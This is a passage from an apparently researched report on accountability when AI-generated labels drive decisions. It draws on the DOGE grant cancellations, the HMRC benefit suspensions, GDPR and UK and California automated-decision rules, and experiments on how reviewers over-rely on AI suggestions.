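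- DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants. Congress had given powers over them to the chair, and a presidential order could not transfer those powers.

Officials would also have lost if they had studied every application carefully and then cancelled the grants for the same reasons. If the chair himself had used a lawful criterion, reading only the spreadsheet would not by itself have violated any of the three rules.

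The plaintiffs had also claimed that cancelling grants en masse without considering each one was "arbitrary and capricious", a ground on which US courts can overturn an agency's decision. This claim comes closest to asserting a duty to inspect, but McMahon did not decide it. Recent Supreme Court orders had left it unclear whether her court could hear such claims about grants, and a ruling would have given the plaintiffs nothing beyond what they had already won.

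She ordered the government to withdraw the letters and barred it from cancelling the same grants again on the same grounds. The order does not require immediate payment, according to The Spokesman-Review. WTOP News reported on the day of the ruling that it was unclear whether the government planned to appeal. The decision comes from a trial court, so other judges may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it.

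### Visa colours, fraud signals and missing return flights

In the humanities case, officials used labels to carry out a political aim. Public bodies have made similar mistakes with routine administrative labels when nobody was trying to justify a particular result.

Until 2020, the UK Home Office used a "streaming tool" that rated visa applications green, amber or red according to their supposed risk, based partly on nationality. The rating determined how much scrutiny an application received. An official still decided each case, so the rating was formally only a way to divide up the work. But the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration warned that the ratings could become decisions in practice.

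The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court with the legal campaign group Foxglove. They argued that it discriminated by nationality and reinforced its own results, because refusing applicants from one country could make later applicants from there look riskier. The Home Office stopped using the tool in August 2020, before a court ruled, but did not accept the allegations.

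The case therefore produced no error rate, and one can't be calculated from the refusals. The colour may have influenced them, and, as with jailed defendants, nobody can observe what the refused applicants would have done. An official could explain a refusal by citing a problem with the application, such as a missing bank statement. That explanation might be true but omit the main reason if she would have overlooked the same problem in a green application.

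The Dutch tax authority kept a list of possible fraudsters called the *Fraude Signalering Voorziening* (FSV), or fraud signalling facility. An entry recorded a signal, such as a suspicion or a request for information, rather than a finding of fraud. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the list covered more than 270,000 people and had no legal basis, and it fined the tax authority €3.7 million in 2022. The list contained wrong and outdated information that staff had not checked, and staff had sometimes assessed the risk of fraud from a person's nationality or appearance.

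Some people on the list could not get a payment arrangement or help with their debts. They generally did not know they were on it, so they could not correct an entry or ask for an explanation. The regulator's findings show that the list was unreliable, but not what share of its signals were wrong.

In 2025, the UK's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), suspended child benefit for about 23,500 families because Home Office travel records suggested that they had left the country and not come back. The records often omitted return journeys. A family from Northern Ireland could fly out of Belfast, return through Dublin and cross the land border without a passport check. Somebody who booked a flight but never boarded it could also appear to have left.

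In a pilot, HMRC had compared the travel records with employment records, which would show if a parent was still working in the UK. It dropped this comparison when it expanded the scheme. After journalists reported the errors in October 2025, HMRC apologised and restored the comparison, and it later accepted that thousands of the families were still eligible. An official could have explained that the system flagged a family because it had no record of their return, but only the family could explain what had really happened, and HMRC stopped the payments before asking them.

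"No record of return" would have been an accurate status. The harm came from treating it as "emigrated". Sales software can lead to the same mistake if it labels a customer "disengaged" because she has not answered an email for a month. She may have been on holiday or phoned the salesperson on a line that the software does not record.

In January 2026, NBC News reported a similar error with an AI tool at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), but the evidence is weaker. ICE had used the tool to find recruits with police experience, who needed less training. The tool labelled most of the new recruits as experienced officers, apparently because their CVs contained the word "officer", including in titles such as "compliance officer". ICE then sent some of them to field offices without the proper training. The report relies on two unnamed officials. Readers cannot see the tool's instructions,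 the number of CVs or what anybody checked, so they cannot tell whether the software failed or someone gave it a poor search rule.

If the account is accurate, the label mattered because it made a check seem unnecessary. A recruit marked "experienced" skipped the longer course where instructors would have noticed that he had no experience. Similarly, people may not check a task again once it is marked "complete".

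### Four breaks between the evidence and the decision

The most basic gap in traceability occurs when an organisation does not record the inputs to a decision. In the humanities case, the government first gave the court 27 documents as its complete record. They did not show how the grants were selected or mention keywords or AI. After the judge ordered a fuller search, the government produced about 3,700 more documents. Anyone who saw only the first 27 would have concluded that the agency had made the decision by itself.

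Fox's spreadsheet preserved his question and ChatGPT's answers, so anyone who had the file could partly trace where the labels came from. The official record, where people affected by the decision would look, did not include this information. Nobody had written down what DEI meant, so that important input was missing from both. A firm that stores every prompt can have the same problem if it never defines "at risk".

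A label can also lose its source when someone copies it. The staff's ratings and ChatGPT's answers came from very different processes, but the final lists used the same "Yes" or "No" for both. Experts at the agency had rated some grants "not applicable" before ChatGPT labelled them as DEI. The list did not show when a chatbot had written a rationale, so McDonald could object to weak reasoning but not to its source.

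When a label is copied, the doubts about it can be lost along with its source. A tax official who enters a signal on a fraud list may know that it rests on one anonymous tip, but a colleague in another office who decides on a payment arrangement sees only that the person is on the list. The same happens in ordinary offices when someone pastes "at risk" from a sales system into a slide. The slide has no link to the customer calls behind the label, and by the next quarterly meeting the label looks like the sales team's considered opinion.

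In the third kind of break, the person who signs a decision is not the person who made it. This can happen even when an organisation keeps complete records. If a log records only that "McDonald" approved 1,400 cancellations, it identifies the wrong person as responsible. An investigator needs to know whether the signatory saw the evidence, whether he could have refused, and what happened when he tried. The last two are known here from the email of 1 April, which exists only because McDonald objected in writing.

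A signature can reflect real oversight. A director who signs 200 letters prepared by her staff, for example, may have set the rules, checked a sample and sent ten back. McDonald had done none of this effectively. For a status field, the equivalent of a signature is often the name of the account that last changed the record. That account may belong to a manager, her assistant, or an automated process that runs under her name.

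The last break occurs when responsibility can be shifted back and forth between people and tools. The government told the court that ChatGPT had made the classifications and that McDonald had made the decisions. Both claims moved responsibility away from Fox and Cavanaugh, who had written the question and compiled the lists. ChatGPT could not be held responsible for anything, and McDonald could hardly be held responsible for the question, having seen the rationales without knowing where they came from.

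### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

Philosophers described this problem long before language models. Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, uses the term "many hands" for harm that results from so many people's work that no one person seems at fault. A programmer writes one part of a system, a manager approves it, and someone else uses it in a way that neither foresaw. Each can truthfully say that their contribution alone would have been harmless.

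Nissenbaum identifies three further obstacles to accountability. People accept software faults as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while refusing liability for what it does. The government's argument about ChatGPT is a clear example of blaming the computer. Nissenbaum still holds that several people can each be fully responsible for the same harm, and that one person's bad conduct does not reduce another's responsibility.

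The humanities case is easier to trace than most of the situations she had in mind, because two people made the important choices and left emails about them. In the HMRC case, the Home Office supplied the travel records, HMRC decided what a missing return meant, and someone decided to drop the comparison with employment records. Each step might have seemed reasonable to the people who took it if they assumed another step would catch the errors.

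When an automated system fails, the blame can also fall on one person who had little control over the system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, the person protects the system and the organisation behind it. Elish's examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. She argues that public accounts of both concentrated on the operators' mistakes and gave less attention to how the systems had limited what the operators could see and do.

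McDonald could have become a moral crumple zone, because his name was on the letters and the government maintained that he had made the decision. The court prevented this by looking at who had compiled the lists. He was still partly responsible, because he had legal authority over the grants, knew that some of the rationales made no sense, and let DOGE use his name.

The two theories can lead to opposite errors. An investigator who thinks only of many hands may excuse a reviewer who could easily have opened the file, while one who looks for the last person to touch the decision may blame a reviewer who had four seconds and no access to the evidence. To avoid both errors, the investigator must establish what each person knew, what they could have changed, and how difficult or risky it would have been to try. If a reviewer followed a label because her employer punishes failed overrides, blaming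 her alone would leave that penalty in place. McLaughlin and Spiess include this kind of penalty in their model.

The same dispute could arise over the hypothetical sales deal in the introduction if the manager withdrew the specialist and the customer signed with a competitor. The vendor could say that "at risk" was only a prediction, the operations team could say that it only set the threshold, and the manager could say that the system had flagged the deal.

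## What the law requires of a labelled decision and what record would meet it

When a vendor, an operations team and a manager each blame someone else for a decision, a court has to establish who made it. A similar question arises in data protection law for decisions that affect people, because the strictest rules apply to those that software makes alone. An organisation that uses labels therefore needs to know whether a label was only advice or the decision itself.

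### When a label counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them and protects the person's rights, or if the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

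This rule can still apply when an employee clicks "approve". LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026) summarises guidelines from EU data protection authorities that treat a decision as solely automated unless a human plays a meaningful part in it.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When she asked for details, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU rejected this argument and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

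Otherwise, nobody would have had to give the woman a useful explanation. The lender had refused the loan but didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA, which did know, could have replied that it hadn't made the decision.

As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the judges used the German court's description that a low score leads to a refusal in almost all cases. They did not measure how strongly lenders rely on the score. The description shows only how often decisions match the score, and they can match often even if the score changes few decisions. An organisation whose staff almost never override a label could therefore find it hard to argue that the label was only advice, even if the label is usually right.

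How far the ruling applies to status fields depends on whom the label describes and how it is used. An "at risk" label on a deal with another company is not a decision about a person, but it could become one if the firm uses it to set the salesperson's bonus. Moving a customer's call to another queue because of a "negative" label hardly affects her, but closing her account might affect her enough for the ruling to apply. "Likely fraud" is the closest to SCHUFA's score, because an insurer that withholds money because of the label affects the customer directly.

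SCHUFA sold its scores to lenders as a separate business. Many software vendors, by contrast, process data only on their customers' instructions, so the customer is responsible for both the label and the decision. A legal dispute is then more likely to be about whether the customer's reviewer did anything meaningful.

### What the organisation has to explain

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to the Vienna court that heard the case, the company also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, so the explanation could not help her understand the refusal.

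An expert appointed by that court wanted the company to disclose the woman's data, the mathematical formula, the value it assigned to each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of other scores from the six months before and after, so that she could check the answer. The CJEU, however, held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is a sufficient explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

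A label that comes from a simple rule is easy to explain. An employer can tell a worker that the system flagged her because she was late five times, and that four times would not have produced a flag. It is harder to explain a label that a language model gave after reading a conversation. The firm can change a passage and run the model again, but one rerun can be misleading because the model may give different answers to the same text. It is also unsafe to pass on the rationale that the model wrote beside the label, because a plausible rationale may not describe how the model reached its answer.

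The case also shows why an organisation has to keep the label it used. The judges held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain any difference between the result it sent the woman and the one that led to the refusal. A firm whose software overwrites its labels every night may be unable to do this.

A company cannot use trade secrets to justify a blanket refusal to explain a decision. If it believes an explanation would reveal them, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A firm that buys labelling software should therefore have a contract that lets it obtain this information from the vendor.

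The right to this explanation is limited to solely automated decisions. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of an AI system's output. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This duty is limited to decisions that significantly affect the person concerned, and to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, the evaluation of workers and credit scoring.

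### What counts as human review

The UK relaxed its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026, when new rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect, according to Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026). Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describing the change as a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards". An organisation may now make most significant decisions automatically if it informs the person, lets them make representations and contest the decision, and provides human intervention when they ask for it. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity data.

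The amended chapter of the UK GDPR, *Rights of the data subject*, defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate someone. Ministers can specify by regulation which cases count as having meaningful human involvement.

According to the regulator's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), the reviewer should understand the system's logic and limitations, take the relevant data into account, and have the authority to change the outcome (ICO, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026). She should review every decision before it takes effect. Occasional spot checks are not enough, and neither is having designed the system or entered its data. The organisation should also keep a record of how the human was involved.

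An insurer whose doctors sign denials in batches without looking at the patients' files would probably fail this test. But one of the ICO's examples suggests that the test may sometimes be easy to pass. A clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a certain number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO regards this as meaningful involvement. If the clock was wrong, the manager may not discover the mistake by reviewing its data, and the ICO does not say whether the manager asked the employee to explain the lateness.

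The guidance also distinguishes a decision from the automatic application of a rule that a human has already set, such as a list of accepted payment cards. A firm might argue that a flag after five late arrivals only applies such a rule. The argument would be much weaker for an "at risk" label from a language model, which has to evaluate what people said.

California's rules are similar but define their scope by the technology used. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in certain areas, which PYMNTS lists as finance, housing, education, work and healthcare. According to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits*, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority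 to change the decision. A manager who studies only a status label and its rationale would not meet the requirement to consider other information.

The rules apply whether or not the tool uses AI. When someone worried that firms might escape the rules by calling their algorithms AI, the state's privacy agency, the CPPA, replied that they cover any technology that processes personal information and replaces human decisions. Littler, an employment law firm, notes that even a simple filter that screens out applicants without a certificate may be covered. It adds that employers can take a tool outside these rules by providing adequate human involvement.

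The AI Act's human oversight duties, by contrast, apply even if a person makes every final decision. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it, and Article 26 requires the organisation using it to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these duties have been delayed until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act but depends on the same high-risk category, so people probably cannot make much use of it before those dates either.

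| Rule | Consequence if nobody meaningfully reviews a significant decision | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The decision is unlawful unless an exception applies | In force |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The organisation owes the person four safeguards, with stricter conditions for sensitive data | In force, but the ICO's guidance was still a draft in August |
| California's rules | The business owes notices and other rights | In force since January, with a deadline of 1 January 2027 for tools already in use |
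| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The provider or user of a high-risk system may have breached its oversight duties | Postponed |

The British requirements may become stricter. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026) says the ICO must also write a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account. The draft guidance does not have that status. In California, the agency's board and the state office that checks regulations have both approved the rules, according to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*.

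### Green's objection to human oversight

Under the first three rules in the table, an organisation has fewer duties if it can claim that a person reviewed the decision, so it has a reason to name a reviewer whether or not she does anything useful. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that many discrimination risks are similar for fully and partly automated decisions, so the person affected may lose protections while facing much the same risk.

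Ben Green, one of the researchers behind the loan experiment described earlier, makes a more general objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies require, and that the policies also legitimise faulty tools. A government can defend a tool it could not otherwise justify by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, and the official can take the blame when something goes wrong.

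The ICO's findings support part of this objection. The ICO engaged with more than 30 employers about automated recruitment, and A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* reports that employers often relied solely on the tools without effective oversight. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. But these findings concern employers who did not provide proper review, whereas Green claims that review often fails even when people try.

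The experiments partly support him, since participants in the emissions study caught only 31% of the errors that they had to understand the rules to spot. But the hotline workers in Allegheny County often noticed when a family's score was too low, so it seems too strong to conclude that people can't oversee software at all.

A defender of oversight rules can reply that the law could require proof of review, not just a reviewer's presence. This would make it harder to use a nominal reviewer as an excuse. It answers Green only in part, because proof that someone reviewed a label doesn't show that she was able to find its mistakes. To show that, an organisation would have to measure how many wrong labels its reviewers catch. Green proposes something close to this. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. None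 of the four rules in the table sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

An organisation can also admit that a decision is automated. If a British firm has thousands of labels and nobody with time to examine them, the person affected may be better off with the four safeguards than with a reviewer who spends four seconds on her case. She would learn about the decision and could ask for a human to examine it properly. The safeguards help less when people are too ill or busy to object, and few people appeal even when they can. Under the EU's Article 22, the firm would first need one of the three exceptions, so it would be more tempted to use a nominal reviewer instead.

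### The record for one label

The AI Act's rules on records mostly cover the system's operation. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it requires the log to identify the people who verified a result only in systems for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. A recruitment system could therefore have a detailed log of its operations without any record of what the recruiter did. In its draft, the ICO asks for a record of the human's involvement but does not give a format.

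In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2019) propose following data through the whole chain of systems, including what happens after each decision. For a label, this means recording where it came from and where it went. If somebody copies "at risk" into a slide, the copy needs an identifier that leads back to the original record.

For the first half of the chain, Wu proposes four fields for each source that a model reads:

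- The hypothesis is the model's answer, such as "price" or "insufficient evidence".
- The reliability bucket is a rough grade for that reading. Atlassian bases it on the length of the source and on whether the model gave a grounded rationale, because a model's own statements of confidence are unreliable.
- The rationale is the reason for the answer, which a person can check against the source.
- The provenance identifies the source.

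A record also needs the rule that combined the readings. At Atlassian, for example, the system drops a general "unresponsive" label if another label also reaches the threshold. For closed deals, it can fall back on the most frequent label among deals with a similar number of conversations. A reader who did not know about this fallback might search the customer's calls for evidence of a label that came from other deals.

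In this invented example, an employer wants a payroll manager with at least five years of payroll experience. Software reads four documents about one applicant and labels her "below requirements". The example is from recruitment because all four sets of rules cover it.

| Source | Model's answer | Reliability | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV, 7 September | Below requirements | High | Three years as payroll officer, 2022 to 2025 |
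| Application form, 7 September | Insufficient evidence | Low | None |
| Phone interview, 9 September | Meets requirements | High | She ran the wages at her family's bakery before 2022 |
| Reference letter, 10 September | Insufficient evidence | Low | None |

The second part of the record covers the label and the decision.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label | "Below requirements", 11 September 2026, 02:14 |
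| Software | Model 4.2, prompt 17, combining rule 6 |
| Score and threshold | 0.72, with the label appearing at 0.60 |
| What would have changed the label | Four more years of payroll work on the CV (score 0.21, no label) |
| On the reviewer's screen | The label and the rationale from the CV, with the other readings one click away |
| Opened | CV, 09:31 to 09:33, and interview transcript, 09:33 to 09:38 |
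| Not opened | Application form and reference letter |
| Further evidence | Applicant's email, 11:20: payroll for 40 staff, 2018 to 2022 |
| Decision | Invite to interview, 11:26, against the label |
| Reason | "The CV lists the bakery job as office manager, but she did the payroll. Seven years in total." |
| Reviewer | HR manager, who can invite or reject without approval |

The first table includes the readings that did not support the label, so an auditor can see that only one of the four documents supported it. Wu's format can also record a person's readings. The HR manager's conclusion from the email could be a fifth row, with "meets requirements" as the answer and the email as the source, so the employer could compare her readings with the model's.

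If the manager had rejected the applicant instead, the employer could use the row on what would have changed the label to give the applicant a short explanation of the kind the CJEU accepts. The rows on opened documents, timing and authority address most of the British and Californian tests. But the record does not show whether the manager understands the software's limitations, so the employer needs separate evidence of the manager's training.

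The employer has to keep the original answers and the exact text that the model read, as well as the version numbers, because a vendor may withdraw an old model and even the same model may answer differently the next time. It must also decide how long to keep these records. Article 26 of the AI Act sets a minimum of six months for the logs, but legal disputes can last much longer. An Austrian court found against Dun & Bradstreet in October 2019, and the CJEU did not rule until February 2025. But the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. The record contains data about the manager as well as the applicant, and an employer could misuse the times at which the manager opened documents to judge how fast she works.

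Software can fill in almost every field, so the reviewer's main work is writing the reason. If each reason takes 30 seconds, forty labels take 20 minutes. That is reasonable for decisions about people's jobs, but probably too much for every amber project. For a colour calculated from dates, a firm could keep only the dates, the threshold and the name of the person who entered them.

### What a complete record cannot show

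Even a complete record does not show that the reviewer thought about the evidence. A log of when the manager opened each document does not prove that she read it, and she could have decided first and written the reason afterwards. The cancellation letters in the humanities grants case gave reasons, including breaches that nobody had examined.

In the payroll example, the applicant's email about the 40 staff is the best evidence that the manager thought about the decision. That information was not in any document the software had read, so she must have noticed that something was unclear and asked about it. The email is more convincing evidence than the seven minutes she spent with the documents open.

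But a reviewer who agrees with a correct label often has nothing to add. Suppose another applicant really has only three years of experience. One manager reads all the documents and writes "not enough payroll experience". Another opens the same documents without reading them and copies that reason from the rationale on the screen. Both managers make the same decision and leave the same record, so the employer could tell them apart only by seeing what they do when the label is wrong.

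## Trials of ways to make reviewers look at the evidence

An employer who cannot tell from the record whether a manager read the file can try to change the conditions in which she reads it. Based on the inspection rule, the employer could make the file easier to check, increase the consequences she faces for missing an error, or correct her estimate of how often the label is wrong. The employer could also have her think about the case before she sees the label.

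A fair trial of these methods has to report results for correct labels as well as wrong ones, because a reviewer who rejects every label also catches every error. In most of these trials, as in the hiring and emissions experiments, the evidence was already on the screen, so the results do not show whether reviewers would open a file to see it.

### A first judgement before the label appears

A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that makes people pause before they accept an answer. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" before settling on a conclusion.

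Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online workers photographs of meals. For each meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from about ten options and then chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. Others used one of three forcing designs: they decided first and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button to see it.

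| Result for the first choice | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers. But people without any AI still did far better on the same meals, so forcing recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's errors.

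Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that forcing also made people reject some good advice. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the figures imply that when its suggestion was correct, participants were right about 72% of the time if they saw it at once and 67% of the time with forcing. Chance could explain this gap. If it is real, forcing improves overall accuracy only when the AI is right less than about 79% of the time, and would reduce accuracy by almost four points with a label that is right 95% of the time.

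The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, but a click takes a second, while a 30-second wait for each deal adds 20 minutes to a list of forty. Participants found the forcing designs more complex than seeing the suggestion at once. Those who liked their system more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a firm that chooses a screen by user satisfaction may pick one with which reviewers miss more errors.

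A firm can save time by delaying only the reviewers who trust the AI too much. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants whose trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds between seeing its recommendation and making their final decision. They relied on the AI more appropriately and decided more accurately. A ten-second "AI is thinking" message, meant to stop people with low trust from rejecting good advice, did not help, but this result is not evidence against pauses for people who trust too much.

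Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether the benefit of judging first lasts. They asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements and rate a defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI also gave a rating, similar to a status label, which was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third.

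In the third case, the AI's rating was wrong. Of the participants who judged the case before seeing the rating, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who judged it afterwards. The first group then saw the rating and could confirm or change it. After that, 43% of them were right, compared with 34% of the other group at the same step, a difference that could be due to chance.

Few participants adopted the AI's answer. Of the 74 who had judged first, 10 ended with the AI's rating, 32 with the right one and 32 with "medium". An override rate would count those who chose "medium" as independent, although the AI's wrong rating had probably made many of them less sure of a correct answer. A firm that has reviewers judge first should therefore store that judgement and recheck cases where the reviewer changed it after seeing the label.

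In a second experiment with 260 people, Agudo and colleagues used clearer evidence, chosen to be obvious, and a scale from 0 to 100. The wrong rating still had some influence. When the statements pointed to innocence, participants who had not yet seen the rating put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, compared with 28 for those who had.

There is less evidence on professionals. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI advice, which they saw either from the start or after making a provisional decision. Those who decided first found the advice less useful. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias among 373 participants. The designs were particularly ineffective for people who do not enjoy demanding thinking,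 who may be the most likely to stop at a label.

Status lists pose a further difficulty, because the manager also uses the labels to decide which files to open. If the system hides "at risk" until she has judged the deal, she has to read all forty. As a compromise, the system could list the ten flagged deals with five others picked at random, without showing which are which. She would then read only fifteen files, and the five extra deals might reveal problems the software had missed.

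### Explanations that are easy to check

An explanation can help a reviewer find a mistake, or merely make the label more convincing. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify the answer, and that for most tasks no explanation makes the answer easy to verify.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this with mazes. Participants had to pick the true exit from four, and an AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an answer. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so people could find the error by following it without solving the maze.

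Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the path was highlighted in the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side. Highlighting made no difference in the small and medium mazes, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help in the medium ones. In a small maze, solving the puzzle takes little more effort than checking the path, so an explanation saves hardly any work. *AI Watchdog* reports that across all five experiments, with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task.

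Checking a deal's label is like checking the large mazes, because reading three transcripts takes a long time. But the mistake behind a wrong "at risk" label is seldom as obvious as a line through a wall. If the rationale is "the finance director asked to delay until next year", with a link to the minute when he said it, the manager can check the quotation quickly, but she still has to judge whether the request threatens the deal. A rationale such as "the customer seems less committed" gives her almost nothing to check, and sentiment labels often have this problem.

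A link to the evidence may lead a manager to check a label because it makes checking faster. Suppose that 5% of labels are wrong, checking the file catches 80% of the errors, and each wrong decision takes her 200 minutes to put right. Checking then saves her 8 minutes per label on average, so she will not open the file if checking takes 10. If a link to the right passage cuts that to 4 minutes, she will open it. But a passage that the software picked to support its label may leave out contrary evidence. If she then catches only 30% of the errors, checking saves her 3 minutes on average, which is less than the 4 it takes.

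A firm that adds links to the evidence should measure how often reviewers open them and how many wrong labels reviewers catch when they do. A high opening rate is not enough by itself, because the links may show reviewers only the evidence that best supports the software's label.

### Warnings and experience of mistakes

A warning takes less of reviewers' time than any other remedy, because they read it only once. Vicente and Matute tested warnings at the University of Deusto in Spain in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026). Participants classified images of fictitious tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common. Above each image, an AI displayed an orange "positive" or a blue "negative", much like a status label. The AI was wrong on 10 of the 60 images, and those 10 all had the same mix of cells.

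| Experiment | Warning | Errors on those images with warning | Without warning |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 29% |
| 2 (198 online participants) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 30% |
| 3 (243 online participants) | Same as in experiment 2 | 32% | 35% |

The warnings reduced errors in the first two experiments, though in the first the reduction was statistically significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted images. In the third experiment, the difference was not significant. People in that experiment who worked without AI made errors on only 4% of the same images, so the label caused many mistakes in an easy task and the warning prevented few of them.

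Vicente and Matute recommend telling people about the risk of error instead of focusing only on accuracy. In the first experiment, another group read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, and that group's error rate was 20%. This rate was between those of the other two groups, but the difference between the two wordings could easily have been due to chance.

Knowing the error rate may not be enough to stop people from following wrong labels. The students who received no warning estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%, yet they followed its wrong labels most often. They could have avoided the mistakes only by noticing which images it got wrong. Warning a manager that the software often misreads calls with several speakers might therefore help more than giving a general accuracy figure, but these experiments did not test such a warning.

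After the AI was switched off, people who had been warned made errors 15% of the time on images of the same kind, compared with 24% for those who had not been warned and 6% for those who had never had the AI. Only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group that had never had the AI. The difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not significant, so it is uncertain whether the warning gave lasting protection.

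People might also learn from the software's mistakes. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which participants who saw an AI fail at the start followed it less, but early errors made no difference in Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment. Experience can even seem to confirm a wrong label, as Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) found in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*.

In one experiment, 105 physicians decided whether to give a fictitious drug to each of 60 patients, whom an AI had labelled "highly sensitive" or "lowly sensitive" to it. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians learned the outcome after each decision, but they still gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others.

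With those treatment rates, we would expect about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients to recover, but only about 14 of the others. The label therefore seemed correct unless a physician compared only the patients who had received the drug. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the other, although the correct rating was 50 for both.

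Misleading recovery rates cannot be the whole explanation. In a second experiment with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered regardless of their label or treatment. The physicians still rated it at 68 and 47. Vinas and colleagues warn that the task was artificial and gave physicians much less information than they have at work, but the experiment shows that outcome feedback does not reliably correct a bad label, even for professionals. A sales firm could make the error easier to see by giving a random sample of "at risk" deals the same support as other deals and comparing the results.

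### Penalties, reasons and planted errors

A firm can raise the stakes for reviewers who have too little to lose from a mistake. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake took longer over their decisions and deferred more to the AI when it was wrong, though the increase in deference was a trend rather than a firm result. Vasconcelos and colleagues' cost-benefit theory predicts the opposite, that people rely less on wrong answers when the stakes are higher. The 2025 result is another reason not to use time spent on a case as a measure of scrutiny.

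Penalising managers only for failed overrides encourages them to agree with the label. A firm that wants to hold a manager to account for accuracy could instead audit a random sample of all her decisions, including those where she followed the label and those that turned out well. The auditor would judge, without seeing the label, whether each decision was reasonable given the evidence available at the time.

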